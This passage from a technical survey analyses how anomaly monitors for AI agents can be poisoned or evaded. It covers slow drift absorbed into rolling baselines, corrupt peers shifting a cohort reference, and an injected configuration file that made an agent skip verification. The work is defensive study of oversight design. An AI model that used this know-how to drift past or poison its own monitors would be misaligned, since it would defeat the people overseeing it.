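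The proof makes one further assumption, which Kloft and Laskov call artificial: that the detector accepts every normal observation. In practice, as the mean moves, some normal observations fall outside the radius. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the mean back. The paper therefore analyses a detector that stops updating and restores a safe earlier state when its false positive rate exceeds a limit α. At most a share α of the normal data can then lose its influence, and the cap on the expected displacement becomes

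(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α)).

For v = 5%, a 0.5% limit on false positives raises the cap only from 0.053 to 0.058, and a 2.5% limit raises it to 0.080. This version also assumes that normal data are symmetric around their mean along the direction of the attack.

To apply the halting rule, an operator must know how often the detector flags normal behaviour (its false positive rate), which requires data known to be normal. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back from training, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate this rate.

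### An experiment on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the results on requests to web servers at a German research institute. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. The attacks came from 20 classes of exploit, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. For each trial they drew 250 normal requests as training points and set the radius to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. They drew one exploit from each class and, for each one, counted how many poisoned requests the detector had to learn from before it accepted the exploit.

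With full control of the new data, the attacker succeeded after overwriting between 0 and 35% of the training points, or at most about 88 requests. In the journal version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2012) give the range as 2 to 35%. The mean moved about half as fast as the formula i/n allows, which the researchers attribute to approximations they made in producing real requests. For each new request, the detector in this test dropped the most similar stored one.

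They used the cap to calculate each class's critical share, the smallest share of traffic with which poisoning could succeed. With 1,000 training requests, the critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, which the paper's text rounds to between 5 and 20%. A simulation agreed closely with the calculation. For the exploit with a critical share of 15.2%, poisoning succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The 2012 version adds the exploit with the lowest critical share, 5.5%, for which poisoning succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

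These shares are low because the exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. An attacker would need a far larger share to make the detector accept something much more unusual. On a busy website, even 5% of the traffic could be expensive to generate. Kloft and Laskov still consider a limit on the attacker's share insufficient by itself, and recommend the halting rule as well. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% false positives did not disturb the detector's normal operation.

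### Own history and peer agents

Kloft and Laskov did not study AI agents, so applying their bounds to agents is an inference. The share v depends mainly on whose behaviour goes into the baseline. An agent's own history contains only its own behaviour, so if the agent is the adversary, or an attacker controls it completely, v is 1, the formula v/(1 − v) has no finite value and no cap holds. A rolling baseline will then adapt to any change in the agent's behaviour that is slow enough. In an experiment in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a rolling reference absorbed a lasting change in an agent's tool use, and the agent's anomaly score fell from a peak of 0.388 to 0.270 within 38 steps.

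The cap can still protect an own-history reference against an outsider who controls only some of the agent's sessions. If planted instructions hijack 5% of sessions and each session has equal weight, the other 95% keep pulling the mean back, so the attacker can move the mean by only about 0.053 radii on average. The cap no longer protects the reference if the attacker changes the agent's prompt or memory for every session.

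A peer reference limits each agent's share. One of 20 equally weighted peers has a 5% share, so it can move their mean by at most about 0.053 radii. At the refund shop, where the peer spread is 6 and the alarm is set at three spreads, that is less than one refund a day. If the monitor leaves a suspected agent out of the calculation, as the refund shop does, that agent has no influence on its own peer reference.

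If the monitor averages over sessions instead of weighting agents equally, and one agent handles ten times as many sessions as each of the other 19, that agent's share is 10 of every 29 sessions, or 34%, and the cap rises to 0.53. An attacker who can register new agents in the peer group can also increase the share without changing any existing agent.

The cap fails if many peers have the same fault. Five bad agents out of 20 can move the mean by 0.33 radii, 10 by one radius and 15 by three radii. If all 20 run on the same model and a faulty update changes them all, v is 1 and the peer reference is no safer than the agent's own history. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how well a peer reference resists poisoning, unless the agents can fail independently.

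The refund shop uses the median of its peers instead of the mean. As long as fewer than half of the peers are corrupt, the median stays within the range of the honest agents' values. But this range may be wide, and a fault that affects most of the peers also moves the median.

An operator can also protect an own-history reference by keeping data from an approved period and testing each updated baseline against it. This adapts Kloft and Laskov's halting rule, using the approved days as the normal data. If the refund agent's approved days follow a bell curve, more than 1% would fall outside the radius once the baseline passed about 43 refunds. Updating would stop at that point, even though the agent generates all the new data. Like a fixed reference, the rule would also delay legitimate changes until a person approved them.

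### Detectors in industrial plants

A detector that learns how several measurements depend on each other might be harder to shift than a simple running mean. Researchers have tested this with autoencoders on industrial control systems. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

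Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, used data from a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore. The attacks used false sensor readings, which could, for example, make a full tank appear empty so that it would overflow. The detector retrained regularly on new readings that had not caused an alarm. The attacker knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule, but any reading the attacker sent went to both the plant's controller and the detector.

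The researchers tried to make the detector accept ten of the plant's recorded attacks. Most were far outside the normal range, so they also tried weaker versions. They succeeded with weaker versions of four attacks when the detector modelled only the falsified sensor and one related signal. Adding two more related signals blocked three of the four. The detector had missed the remaining attack even before any poisoning, and lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the attacker from hiding it. The researchers concluded that such detectors "cannot easily be manipulated".

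Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, which tested seven attacks from the same plant. Their more successful poisoning method hid all seven when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined 10, 20 or 30. For two of these attacks, the detector modelled the same four signals that had blocked poisoning in the 2020 study. The earlier resistance was therefore not a general property of autoencoders. The results don't show which change made the difference, because the researchers had changed several things, including how they simulated the attacks and scaled the data.

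Poisoning an autoencoder can still take a lot of data. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues often needed several times as many poisoned readings as the detector had in its training set. With unlimited time they could make it accept almost any attack, but over a long period a human operator might notice the poisoning, or natural changes in the plant might undo it. The detector's last layer could produce only values between −1 and 1, so no amount of poisoning could make it predict a reading outside that range.

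In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues extended the work to a simulated chemical plant. The earlier tests had used recorded data, which do not change when an attacker falsifies a reading. In a working plant, the controller responds to the false reading, which changes other measurements and can make the poisoning easier to detect and the attack less effective.

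This protection may be weaker for AI agents. The attacker in the plant falsified one sensor while the others still reported real conditions. An agent produces most of the features in its own trace, so it could change several of them together. The closest equivalent to an independent sensor would be a record the agent does not write, such as the payment provider's count of refunds.

### Tested defences

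Kravchik and colleagues tested three changes to the detector. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 forced attackers to use more poisoned readings and made many attempts fail. On the plant's data, the researchers could lower it to 0.05 without any false alarms.

Poisoning was also harder when the detector examined longer sequences of readings, but detection was slightly less accurate. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks detected, was 0.846 for single readings and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 readings.

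The third defence ran two detectors, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and raised an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial signals, hiding a large attack took 8 poisoned samples against the short-sequence detector, 5 against the long-sequence one and 62 against the pair, because the attacker had to shift both baselines at once. Two rolling windows of different lengths might protect an agent monitor in a similar way, although the study did not test this. An agent that writes all its own history could still shift both baselines with enough time.

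Another approach is to clean the data before the detector learns from them. Kloft and Laskov describe a method by Cretu and colleagues that builds many small models from different parts of the data and removes anything that one of them flags as anomalous. This method can filter out small amounts of accidental contamination, but an attacker who knows the small models can still poison the detector with data that none of them flags.

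*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. A separate model estimates each machine's remaining life, and the monitor compares the estimate with the median of the last few it accepted for that machine. Using the median means that a single corrupt entry has little effect, and the monitor never adds a flagged estimate to the history. Neither defence would stop the attack that Kloft and Laskov analysed, because the detector accepts every observation in that attack.

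A physical law also protects the ConfGuard monitor. A machine's remaining life cannot rise, and it falls by at most one operating cycle for each cycle the machine runs. The monitor moves its reference forward at this known rate, which an attacker cannot change, instead of learning the rate from the data. Each accepted estimate can still be wrong by as much as the alarm threshold allows, so small errors could accumulate. A refund agent has no comparable law, so its operator would have to set a limit on how fast the baseline may move.

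Excluding flagged data from the baseline can also cause false alarms. If normal behaviour has changed, the monitor rejects the new data, keeps its outdated reference and may then reject the next observations too. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this on simulated aircraft engines. When they set the threshold as if each observation were independent, aiming for 5% false alarms, the monitor flagged 14.0% of normal observations. They then calibrated the monitor on the complete histories of normal engines, letting it update itself as it would in use. With the same target, it flagged 2.7% of normal observations across all their test data.

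## Experiments that use the agent's own history

The calculations above mostly assume that normal behaviour is known or can be estimated from well-behaved data. Experiments that use the agent's own history can't rely on that assumption. Researchers usually inject a fault at a known moment so that they can measure how long the alarm takes, and in several studies they also simulate the agent.

### Gradual drift in simulated robots

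Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how fast drift must be for a monitor to detect it. The agents were control policies trained by reinforcement learning to move four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). Unlike language-model agents, they read no text and call no tools.

Hong gave each robot a world model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. The detectors monitored the prediction error:

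e = ‖predicted next state − observed next state‖².

Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the first 300 were normal steps that supplied the baseline. Hong then added an error to the robot's velocity readings and increased it by ε at every step. Hong tested 16 values of ε, the drift rate, from 0.0001 to 0.5, with 80 episodes for each combination of robot, detector setting and rate. The main experiment took 46,080 episodes.

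Hong compared three families of detector:

- The Doubt Index smooths the prediction error and measures its distance from the baseline in standard deviations. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a limit z for W steps in a row.
- The variance detector raises an alarm when the error has varied much more over the last 50 steps than it did in the baseline.
- The percentile detector compares recent errors with the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline, without smoothing.

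For every robot and detector, the detection rate rose steeply from near zero to near 100% as the drift became faster. The table shows where this rise occurred for the Doubt Index.

| Robot | Threshold drift rate per step | Did the robot fall before detection? |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | No |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | Yes |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | To a small extent |
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | No |

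The ranges are wide because the threshold depends on the detector's settings. For each robot, the threshold roughly followed a power law, ε* ∝ z^α × W^β, but the exponents differed. Doubling z multiplies the threshold by about 2.5 for Ant and only 1.3 for HalfCheetah. A single formula for all four robots fitted poorly, so an operator could not tune the detector on one robot and rely on the same settings for another. A more accurate world model did not help, because the Doubt Index measures the model's errors relative to their normal variation, and both shrank.

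Hong's baseline stayed fixed at the first 300 steps, so slow drift could not have been averaged into it, as can happen with a rolling window. The drift went undetected because it was small compared with normal variation. It had only 700 steps to grow, so a rate of 0.0003 per step produced an error of at most 0.21. Hong's threshold is therefore the slowest drift detectable within 700 steps, and the same detectors would probably catch slower drifts in a longer episode.

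Hong also tested an error that oscillated around zero, completing one cycle every 100 steps. No detector found it at any intensity. Hong attributes this to positive and negative deviations cancelling out, but the detectors use squared errors, which cannot cancel. The oscillation's smaller size may explain part of the result. At ε = 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of the episode, while the oscillation never exceeds 0.01. But size is not the whole explanation, because an oscillation of 0.5 went undetected on HalfCheetah, where the most sensitive settings could detect a steady drift of about 0.21. Oscillating drift does seem hard to detect in these simulations, but the reason remains unclear.

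Hopper, a one-legged robot, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift. Still, the timing problem is general. If an agent can empty an account in three tool calls, a monitor that needs 50 observations will not prevent the loss.

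False alarm rates varied just as much between robots. On Walker2d, the detectors raised an alarm in 12–44% of episodes with almost no drift. CUSUM raised one in more than 95% of drift-free episodes, because the world model's errors change during an episode even when nothing is wrong.

### Adaptive monitors for language-model agents

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, compared fixed limits with a monitor that keeps adjusting to recent behaviour. Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring works in four steps:

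1. Convert each measurement, such as response time or cost, into a score against its own rolling window, by default the last 80 observations.
2. Combine the scores into five groups, which cover capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost.
3. Compare each group's score with its own exponentially smoothed average, and flag a large gap.
4. Check whether the combination of all five scores is unusual, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the scores normally vary together.

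The fourth step can detect combined changes, such as a sudden gain in speed with a loss of safety, even if neither is extreme by itself. Shukla injected goal drift, in which agents depart from their instructions, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Method | Average delay | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Smoothed averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
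| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| Full adaptive method | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The adaptive monitor was faster and raised fewer false alarms, but these figures come from simulated event streams. Shukla also collected 8,400 events from a workplace assistant in actual use and had two people label the anomalies, but reports no separate results for those events. The simulation results are also not entirely consistent. The text gives a saving of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over static thresholds across all types of anomaly, but the table implies 6.7 seconds for goal drift.

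Judging by its equations, the method may also stop reacting to a steady climb. Once the climb fills the 80-observation window, the score in the first step stops rising, for the reason given earlier. The smoothed average in the third step then catches up with the score, and the gap between them shrinks to zero. The Mahalanobis check might still react if its own average covers a long enough period. Shukla's delays are a matter of seconds, so they are little evidence of how the method would handle an agent that changes over several months.

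*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for groups of cooperating agents. The index relies more on a fixed reference, with an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline. It combines 12 measures of stability, each between 0 and 1, in four weighted groups: response consistency (30%), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries (20%). The monitor computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

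Averaging 12 measures makes the index insensitive to a severe change in one of them. If an agent started choosing completely different tools, and tool-selection stability fell from 1 to 0 while the other 11 measures stayed at 1, the index would fall only to about 0.92. Even if all three tool-use measures fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. An operator using the index would need separate alarms for the measures that matter most.

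Rath's figures on agent drift all come from simulation. Across 847 workflows, the index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The simulation's assumptions determine how fast its agents deteriorate, so these figures are not evidence of how often real agents drift or how much harm drift does.

### Variation without drift

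A baseline for a real agent must allow for variation in a language model's answers even when nothing has changed. One cause is temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two models the same prompts 20 or 30 times each. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the number of distinct answers was still 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7 it was nearly 99% for both. Small changes to the wording of the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's figure at temperature 0 from 24% to 57%.

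These were single text answers, and many of the differences may have been harmless paraphrases. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied the actions of agents that searched for documents to answer questions. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences, depending on the model.

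Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, separated the choice of tools from what the agent passes to them. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The models were real, but the ten tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. For two runs, the similarity of the tool sequences is

1 − (number of edits that turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer sequence).

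If a refund agent looks up an order, checks the policy and issues a refund in one run, but skips the policy check in another, the similarity between the two tool sequences is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Yagubyan found an average similarity of 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, which were scored on a different scale based on shared values. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases, so a monitor that compares exact wording would flag almost everything, while the order of tools gives a steadier baseline.

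How consistently an agent behaves depends on the model and the task. Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences per task, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the other five models. Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague requests, such as asking for help to prepare for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. An agent that starts to receive vaguer requests could therefore look as if it had drifted.

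Models also succeeded more often on tasks where their tool order was consistent, with a success rate of 90.2% compared with 61.2% on the less consistent tasks. Differences in tool arguments did not predict failure, because many were only alternative spellings or date formats. A security monitor still has to check arguments, because an attacker can change the recipient of a payment without changing the tool order.

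Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could check only the first two tool calls, since 60% of divergences began there. This might save effort in reliability testing, but it would miss an agent that an attacker hijacks through the result of its third call.

Consistency is also an imperfect sign of good behaviour. In Mehta's experiment, models behaved consistently but answered wrongly on between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model. Such errors made up 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total, and they would be classed as normal in a comparison with the agent's own history.

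A monitor may also need many runs to establish a change, because the agent's behaviour normally varies. Suppose the refund agent used to skip an optional fraud check in 10% of runs and now skips it in 20%. The monitor would need about 225 runs from each period for the difference to reach three standard errors. If the specification required the check, a single run without it would be a violation.

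### Setting the threshold

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) show how a calibration mistake can produce false alarms for some agents and hide drift in others. They propose a monitor for the written reasoning of agents at financial institutions. It turns each reasoning record into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average vector from an approved set of runs, which they call the Golden Path, serves as a fixed reference. The monitor measures the angle between this reference and the average vector from the agent's 100 most recent runs.

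To choose a threshold, an operator needs to know how far apart two such averages lie when nothing has changed. One obvious method splits the approved runs into halves and compares them. But the monitor never compares two halves in use, and the noise in an average depends on how many runs it contains. For two averages of n and m runs, the noise is proportional to

1/n + 1/m.

Narayanan and Nagaraj require at least 500 approved runs for their most important agents. Splitting these runs in half to set the threshold compares 250 runs with 250, which gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. In use, the monitor compares 500 runs with 100, which gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. The threshold is therefore too low, and in their simulation it flagged about 90% of normal agents in this tier instead of the intended 5%.

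For the least important agents, which need only 50 approved runs, the error goes the other way and makes the threshold too high. Comparing 25 runs with 25 gives a distance of 0.08, while comparing 50 with 100 gives 0.03. For one agent with injected drift, the threshold was 0.126 instead of about 0.052, so the agent was only flagged for human review when its drift was large enough for quarantine. A drift with a distance between those two thresholds would have raised no alarm.

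The solution is to set thresholds using random samples of the same sizes that the monitor will compare in use. With these thresholds, the monitor passed all ten normal agents and quarantined all seven drifting ones. However, the study used no language model. The vectors were random numbers, and the injected drift was large.

Thresholds did not transfer well between models in tests with real models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set detection rules using dialogues with GPT-4o mini, then applied them unchanged to Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model had 18 dialogues with scheduled drift and 12 without. A CUSUM rule detected the drift within 33 turns in 6 of Llama's 18 drifting dialogues and 1 of Gemma's. A simpler threshold rule raised an alarm in 11 of Llama's 18 drifting dialogues and 6 of its 12 stable ones, little better than chance. It did better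 on Gemma, with alarms in 16 of 18 drifting dialogues and 3 of 12 stable ones. An operator who changes an agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor as well as the baseline.

The length of the comparison window also matters, because a long window can hide a brief change in behaviour. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes a panel of language models in which one model's behaviour changes. The monitor compares how each model answered questions with known answers in two time windows. Normal variation gave a difference of about 0.033. When the changed behaviour filled a fifth of the newer window, the difference was 0.074 and easy to detect. When it filled a tenth, the difference was 0.036, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. Three days of bad behaviour in a 30-day window could similarly go unnoticed.

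### Turning recorded runs into rules

Another approach is to learn from past runs which steps may follow each other and under what conditions. This avoids a problem that *Trajectory Guard* (2026) found when it represented each run by the average of its steps. One bad step among many normal ones barely changes the average, and standard outlier detectors had F1 scores below 0.70.

TraceAegis, the system that Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TraceAegis*, learns from recordings made at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The recordings contain each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the run, but not the agent's prompt or reasoning. One of the test agents was a clinic assistant that reads a patient's description, identifies the symptoms and consults the right medical departments. TraceAegis builds its rules in four steps:

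1. Give each tool a level, based on the earliest point at which it appears in any normal run. The tools that analyse symptoms come first. The orthopaedics and psychiatry tools share a level, because runs use them in either order.
2. Split each run into execution units that follow one path down the levels. A run that consults orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, each with the symptom analysis followed by one department.
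3. Turn each unit into a rule with a condition and an action, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. Use a language model to merge rules that have the same sequence of tools. If arm pain also led to orthopaedics, the merged rule accepts both symptoms.

TraceAegis first checks a new run's structure. It flags any run containing an execution unit that never appeared in the normal runs, such as a department visit before any symptom analysis. If the structure is familiar, a language model checks the conditions. This second check can catch an agent that uses a normal sequence of tools but sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

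Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic assistant and on an agent that handles purchase requests. Both agents worked in artificial scenarios, with 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal runs each. The researchers created the abnormal runs by changing the user's task or the tools' responses. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of the clinic assistant's abnormal runs, compared with 77.7% when the same model judged the runs without learned rules. With GPT-OSS-120B, the detection rate rose from 77.7% without the rules to 97.0% with them.

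The published scores imply that half of the test runs were abnormal. They also imply that TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 3% of the clinic's normal runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 36% with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. If only 1% of runs were abnormal, only about 23% of alarms would be correct, even with DeepSeek-V3.

Splitting the runs into units was essential. Without this step, the F1 score with GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.948 to 0.499, below the model's score of 0.865 with no learned rules. Rules learned from whole runs mixed up several medical departments, and one rule left out the oncology visit.

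Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. The company's security testers injected 140 faults into the agent's sequence of steps, and TraceAegis detected 132 of them. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified the results. The researchers give no false positive rate for this test, so it is unknown how often TraceAegis raised unnecessary alarms.

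*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from recordings of an agent and enforces them while the agent runs. The recordings come from a staging period in which people give the agent only valid tasks. The system builds a graph of the tool calls that directly followed one another and forbids any path outside it. It then groups similar inputs to each tool and derives limits from each group. Numerical limits cover input length, time of day and run duration. For text, a language model writes patterns that describe the permitted values.

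A person can read and edit the resulting policy, which is useful because the learned patterns can be wrong. One policy in the paper should restrict a research agent to text files in two folders. But its pattern also accepts any path without spaces that begins in the current folder and ends in ".txt", so the folder restriction has no effect.

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support system, both running on GPT-4.1. For each application, they used 60 valid tasks for staging, 40 more for testing, and 10 invalid or malicious tasks. AgentGuardian caught 18 of the 20 invalid or malicious tasks; both misses were in IT support. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Some of these tasks were easy to recognise, such as one with a malformed email address, while others asked the agent to run a suspicious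 system command.

AgentGuardian wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 valid tasks. Four had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four followed legitimate sequences of tools that had not occurred during staging. In another 6 valid tasks, it flagged a mistake by the model, such as an invented file name. The researchers count these separately because the alarms were correct, but users would still have had problems with 14 of the 80 valid requests.

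### Bad recordings and changed jobs

Both systems treat the recorded runs as examples of good behaviour, so the rules will permit any bad behaviour the runs include. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, and suggest removing rare inputs or having IT staff review them. Removing rare inputs does not help if the bad behaviour is common, and it may also remove legitimate tasks that seldom occur. A version of this problem appeared in their own tests, where a smaller model's planning mistakes entered the recordings and produced worse policies.

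Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis so that new runs can add relationships between tools but never cancel earlier ones, so a single bad recording could have a lasting effect. Suppose the refund agent normally looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund, but in one recorded run it issued the refund before checking the policy. The last two tools would then share a level in the hierarchy, because they have appeared in both orders, and TraceAegis would split later runs into "look up, check" and "look up, refund". An agent that skipped the policy check would match the second of these permitted units, and only TraceAegis's check on conditions might still catch it. More correct runs would not restore the original order, so the operator would have to remove the bad run and rebuild the rules.

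Narayanan and Nagaraj require staff to read at least 10% of the approved reasoning records before the monitor can use them. This catches widespread problems better than rare ones. If 25 of 500 records are bad, a random sample of 50 will include at least one about 93% of the time. If only 5 are bad, the sample will miss all of them about 59% of the time. Five bad records in 500 do little harm to a reference based on an average, but even one may be enough to make a system that permits every sequence it has observed accept bad behaviour.

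*AgentGuard* (2026), a different system despite the similar name, learns from recorded coding-agent runs that reviewers have already identified as failures. It looks for recurring patterns in these runs and creates rules against those patterns. It therefore does not need a clean record of normal behaviour, but someone has to identify the failures first, and the rules may not cover a new kind of failure.

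A change in the agent's job creates the opposite problem, because correct recordings become out of date. If the shop gives its refund agent a new tool for exchanges, AgentGuardian will reject every use of it until a new staging period has covered exchanges. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other changes that can have a similar effect, including updates to the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or its refusal policy. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its model version changes, discard the old reference and approve a new one. This prevents the monitor from using an outdated reference, but the agent cannot work until the new one is approved.

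Updating the rules automatically would avoid the interruption but bring back the moving baseline. In their tests, Abaev and colleagues let most numerical values reach twice the learned limit before counting a violation. If an operator kept that tolerance and regularly relearned the limits from accepted runs, an agent could double its largest accepted value at each update. After five updates, the limit could be 32 times the original. Comparing each new policy with the first approved one would reveal the increase.

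## Experiments that compare an agent with its peers

Comparing an agent with its peers can show whether other agents changed at the same time, which the agent's own history cannot show. The peers form a cohort, a group of agents that do similar work over the same period.

The method comes from fraud detection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010) describes peer group analysis, which Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001. It groups similar accounts, follows the average weekly amount in each, and measures how far one account has moved from the centre of its group. An account whose spending doubles in December is unremarkable if similar accounts do the same. Companies use the same idea to look for dishonest employees, comparing the files one person opens with those opened by colleagues in the same department.

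### Choosing the cohort

An operator can group agents by task, role, model or permissions. Agents with the same task have comparable workloads, and agents with the same role use similar tools. Permissions matter because an agent that can approve $1,000 refunds will behave differently from one limited to $200. Grouping by model removes differences in style between models, but it also hides any fault shared by all agents that run on the same model.

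If a cohort is too broad, its spread becomes so wide that little looks unusual. Suppose the shop groups the refund agent's 20 peers, which each issue 42 refunds a day, with 20 order-tracking agents that each issue two. The median is 22 and every agent is 20 away from it, which gives a rescaled spread of about 30. The agent that climbed to 90 refunds a day scores only 2.3, below the alarm threshold of 3. An order-tracking agent that starts issuing 42 refunds a day would also go undetected, because half the cohort does the same.

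Broad groups can cause false alarms too. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026), which studied ordinary computer programs, found that several detectors put all running programs in one category. A web server and a program that prints files then share a definition of normal, although the server mostly uses the network and the other program mostly reads files. Yan and colleagues grouped programs by name instead. On one dataset, their detector raised 1,941 false alarms, compared with 252,117 and 83,779 for two detectors with broad categories. But a third detector with broad categories raised only 2,381, so the grouping does not explain the whole difference. Their detector also found fewer attack-related items, 19 compared with 61 and 53 for the first two.

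A baseline drawn from too few peers is unreliable. Suppose an agent's five peers issue 33, 41, 42, 42 and 50 refunds today. The median is 42, and the peers' distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 0 and 8. The median distance is 1, or about 1.5 after rescaling. If the agent issues 47 refunds, it scores 3.4 and triggers an alarm, even though one of its peers issued 50.

*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (2022) sets a minimum similarity for a hospital's peers and lets the size of the peer group vary. With a fixed size, a hospital with few close matches would also be compared with distant ones, which would distort the comparison. For an agent with an unusual job, a minimum similarity may leave no usable cohort, and the monitor then needs another reference. Whoever sets the cohorts must also stop agents from choosing their own, which some proposed designs do with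 signed group membership.

### Why the median survives a bad minority

A bad agent can go undetected if some of its peers are also bad. Suppose some of the refund agent's 20 peers also issue 90 refunds a day, while the honest ones follow a bell curve with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 6. If the monitor uses the mean and standard deviation, the bad peers raise the mean and greatly increase the standard deviation, because its formula squares each peer's distance from the mean.

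The median depends only on the order of the values. Four bad peers out of 20 move it from 42 to about 44, and it would stay there if they issued 9,000 refunds each. The median absolute deviation resists extreme values for the same reason. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The table gives the refund agent's score at 90 refunds a day, ignoring random variation.

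| Bad peers out of 20 | Score from mean and standard deviation | Score from median and median absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | **8.0** | **8.0** |
| 1 | **3.8** | **7.5** |
| 2 | 2.8 | **6.9** |
| 4 | 1.9 | **5.6** |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Two bad peers are enough to stop the first method from flagging the agent, while the second still flags it with seven. The median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of the peers are bad, but in this example the second method stops flagging the agent when eight of the 20 peers are bad, because the spread has grown to almost three times its normal size.

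The median absolute deviation fails as a measure of spread for rare behaviour. If more than half of the cohort never emails outside addresses, the median and the spread are both zero, and an agent that sends one such email gets an infinite score. The operator has to set a minimum spread or use a rule for such features.

### Subtracting the cohort's change

The peer score compares levels, so it keeps flagging an agent whose work is permanently different. An agent that handles only disputed orders might issue 20 refunds a day, which is 3.7 spreads below its peers every day. Comparing changes avoids this:

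adjusted score = (agent's own change − median change of its peers) / spread of the peers' changes.

The monitor measures each change from the same agent's approved baseline. For the refund agent, suppose the peers' changes have a spread of 5.

| Day | Own change | Cohort's median change | Difference | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the slow climb | +50 | 0 | 50 | **10.0** |
| Holiday | +50 | +48 | 2 | 0.4 |
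| Sale day, with a fault in one agent | +45 | +20 | 25 | **5.0** |
| Faulty update to every agent | +50 | +50 | 0 | 0.0 |

On the sale day, a monitor that compares each agent with its own history would flag most of the shop's agents, because a rise of 20 is four standard deviations for the refund agent. Subtracting the cohort's change leaves only the alarm for the faulty agent. It also makes a fixed reference easier to maintain. If the shop grows and every agent's workload rises, the growth cancels out and nobody has to approve new baselines at once.

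Subtracting the cohort's change does not help when the baseline is rolling, because that change is zero during the slow climb and the agent's score still settles at about 1.6.

Busy periods also tend to multiply workloads instead of adding a fixed amount to them. On the holiday, the agent that handles disputed orders might go from 20 refunds to 43, the same percentage increase as its peers. Its increase is 25 refunds smaller than the cohort's, which gives a score of −5 and a false alarm. Comparing the logarithms of the counts fixes this, because equal percentage changes then cancel.

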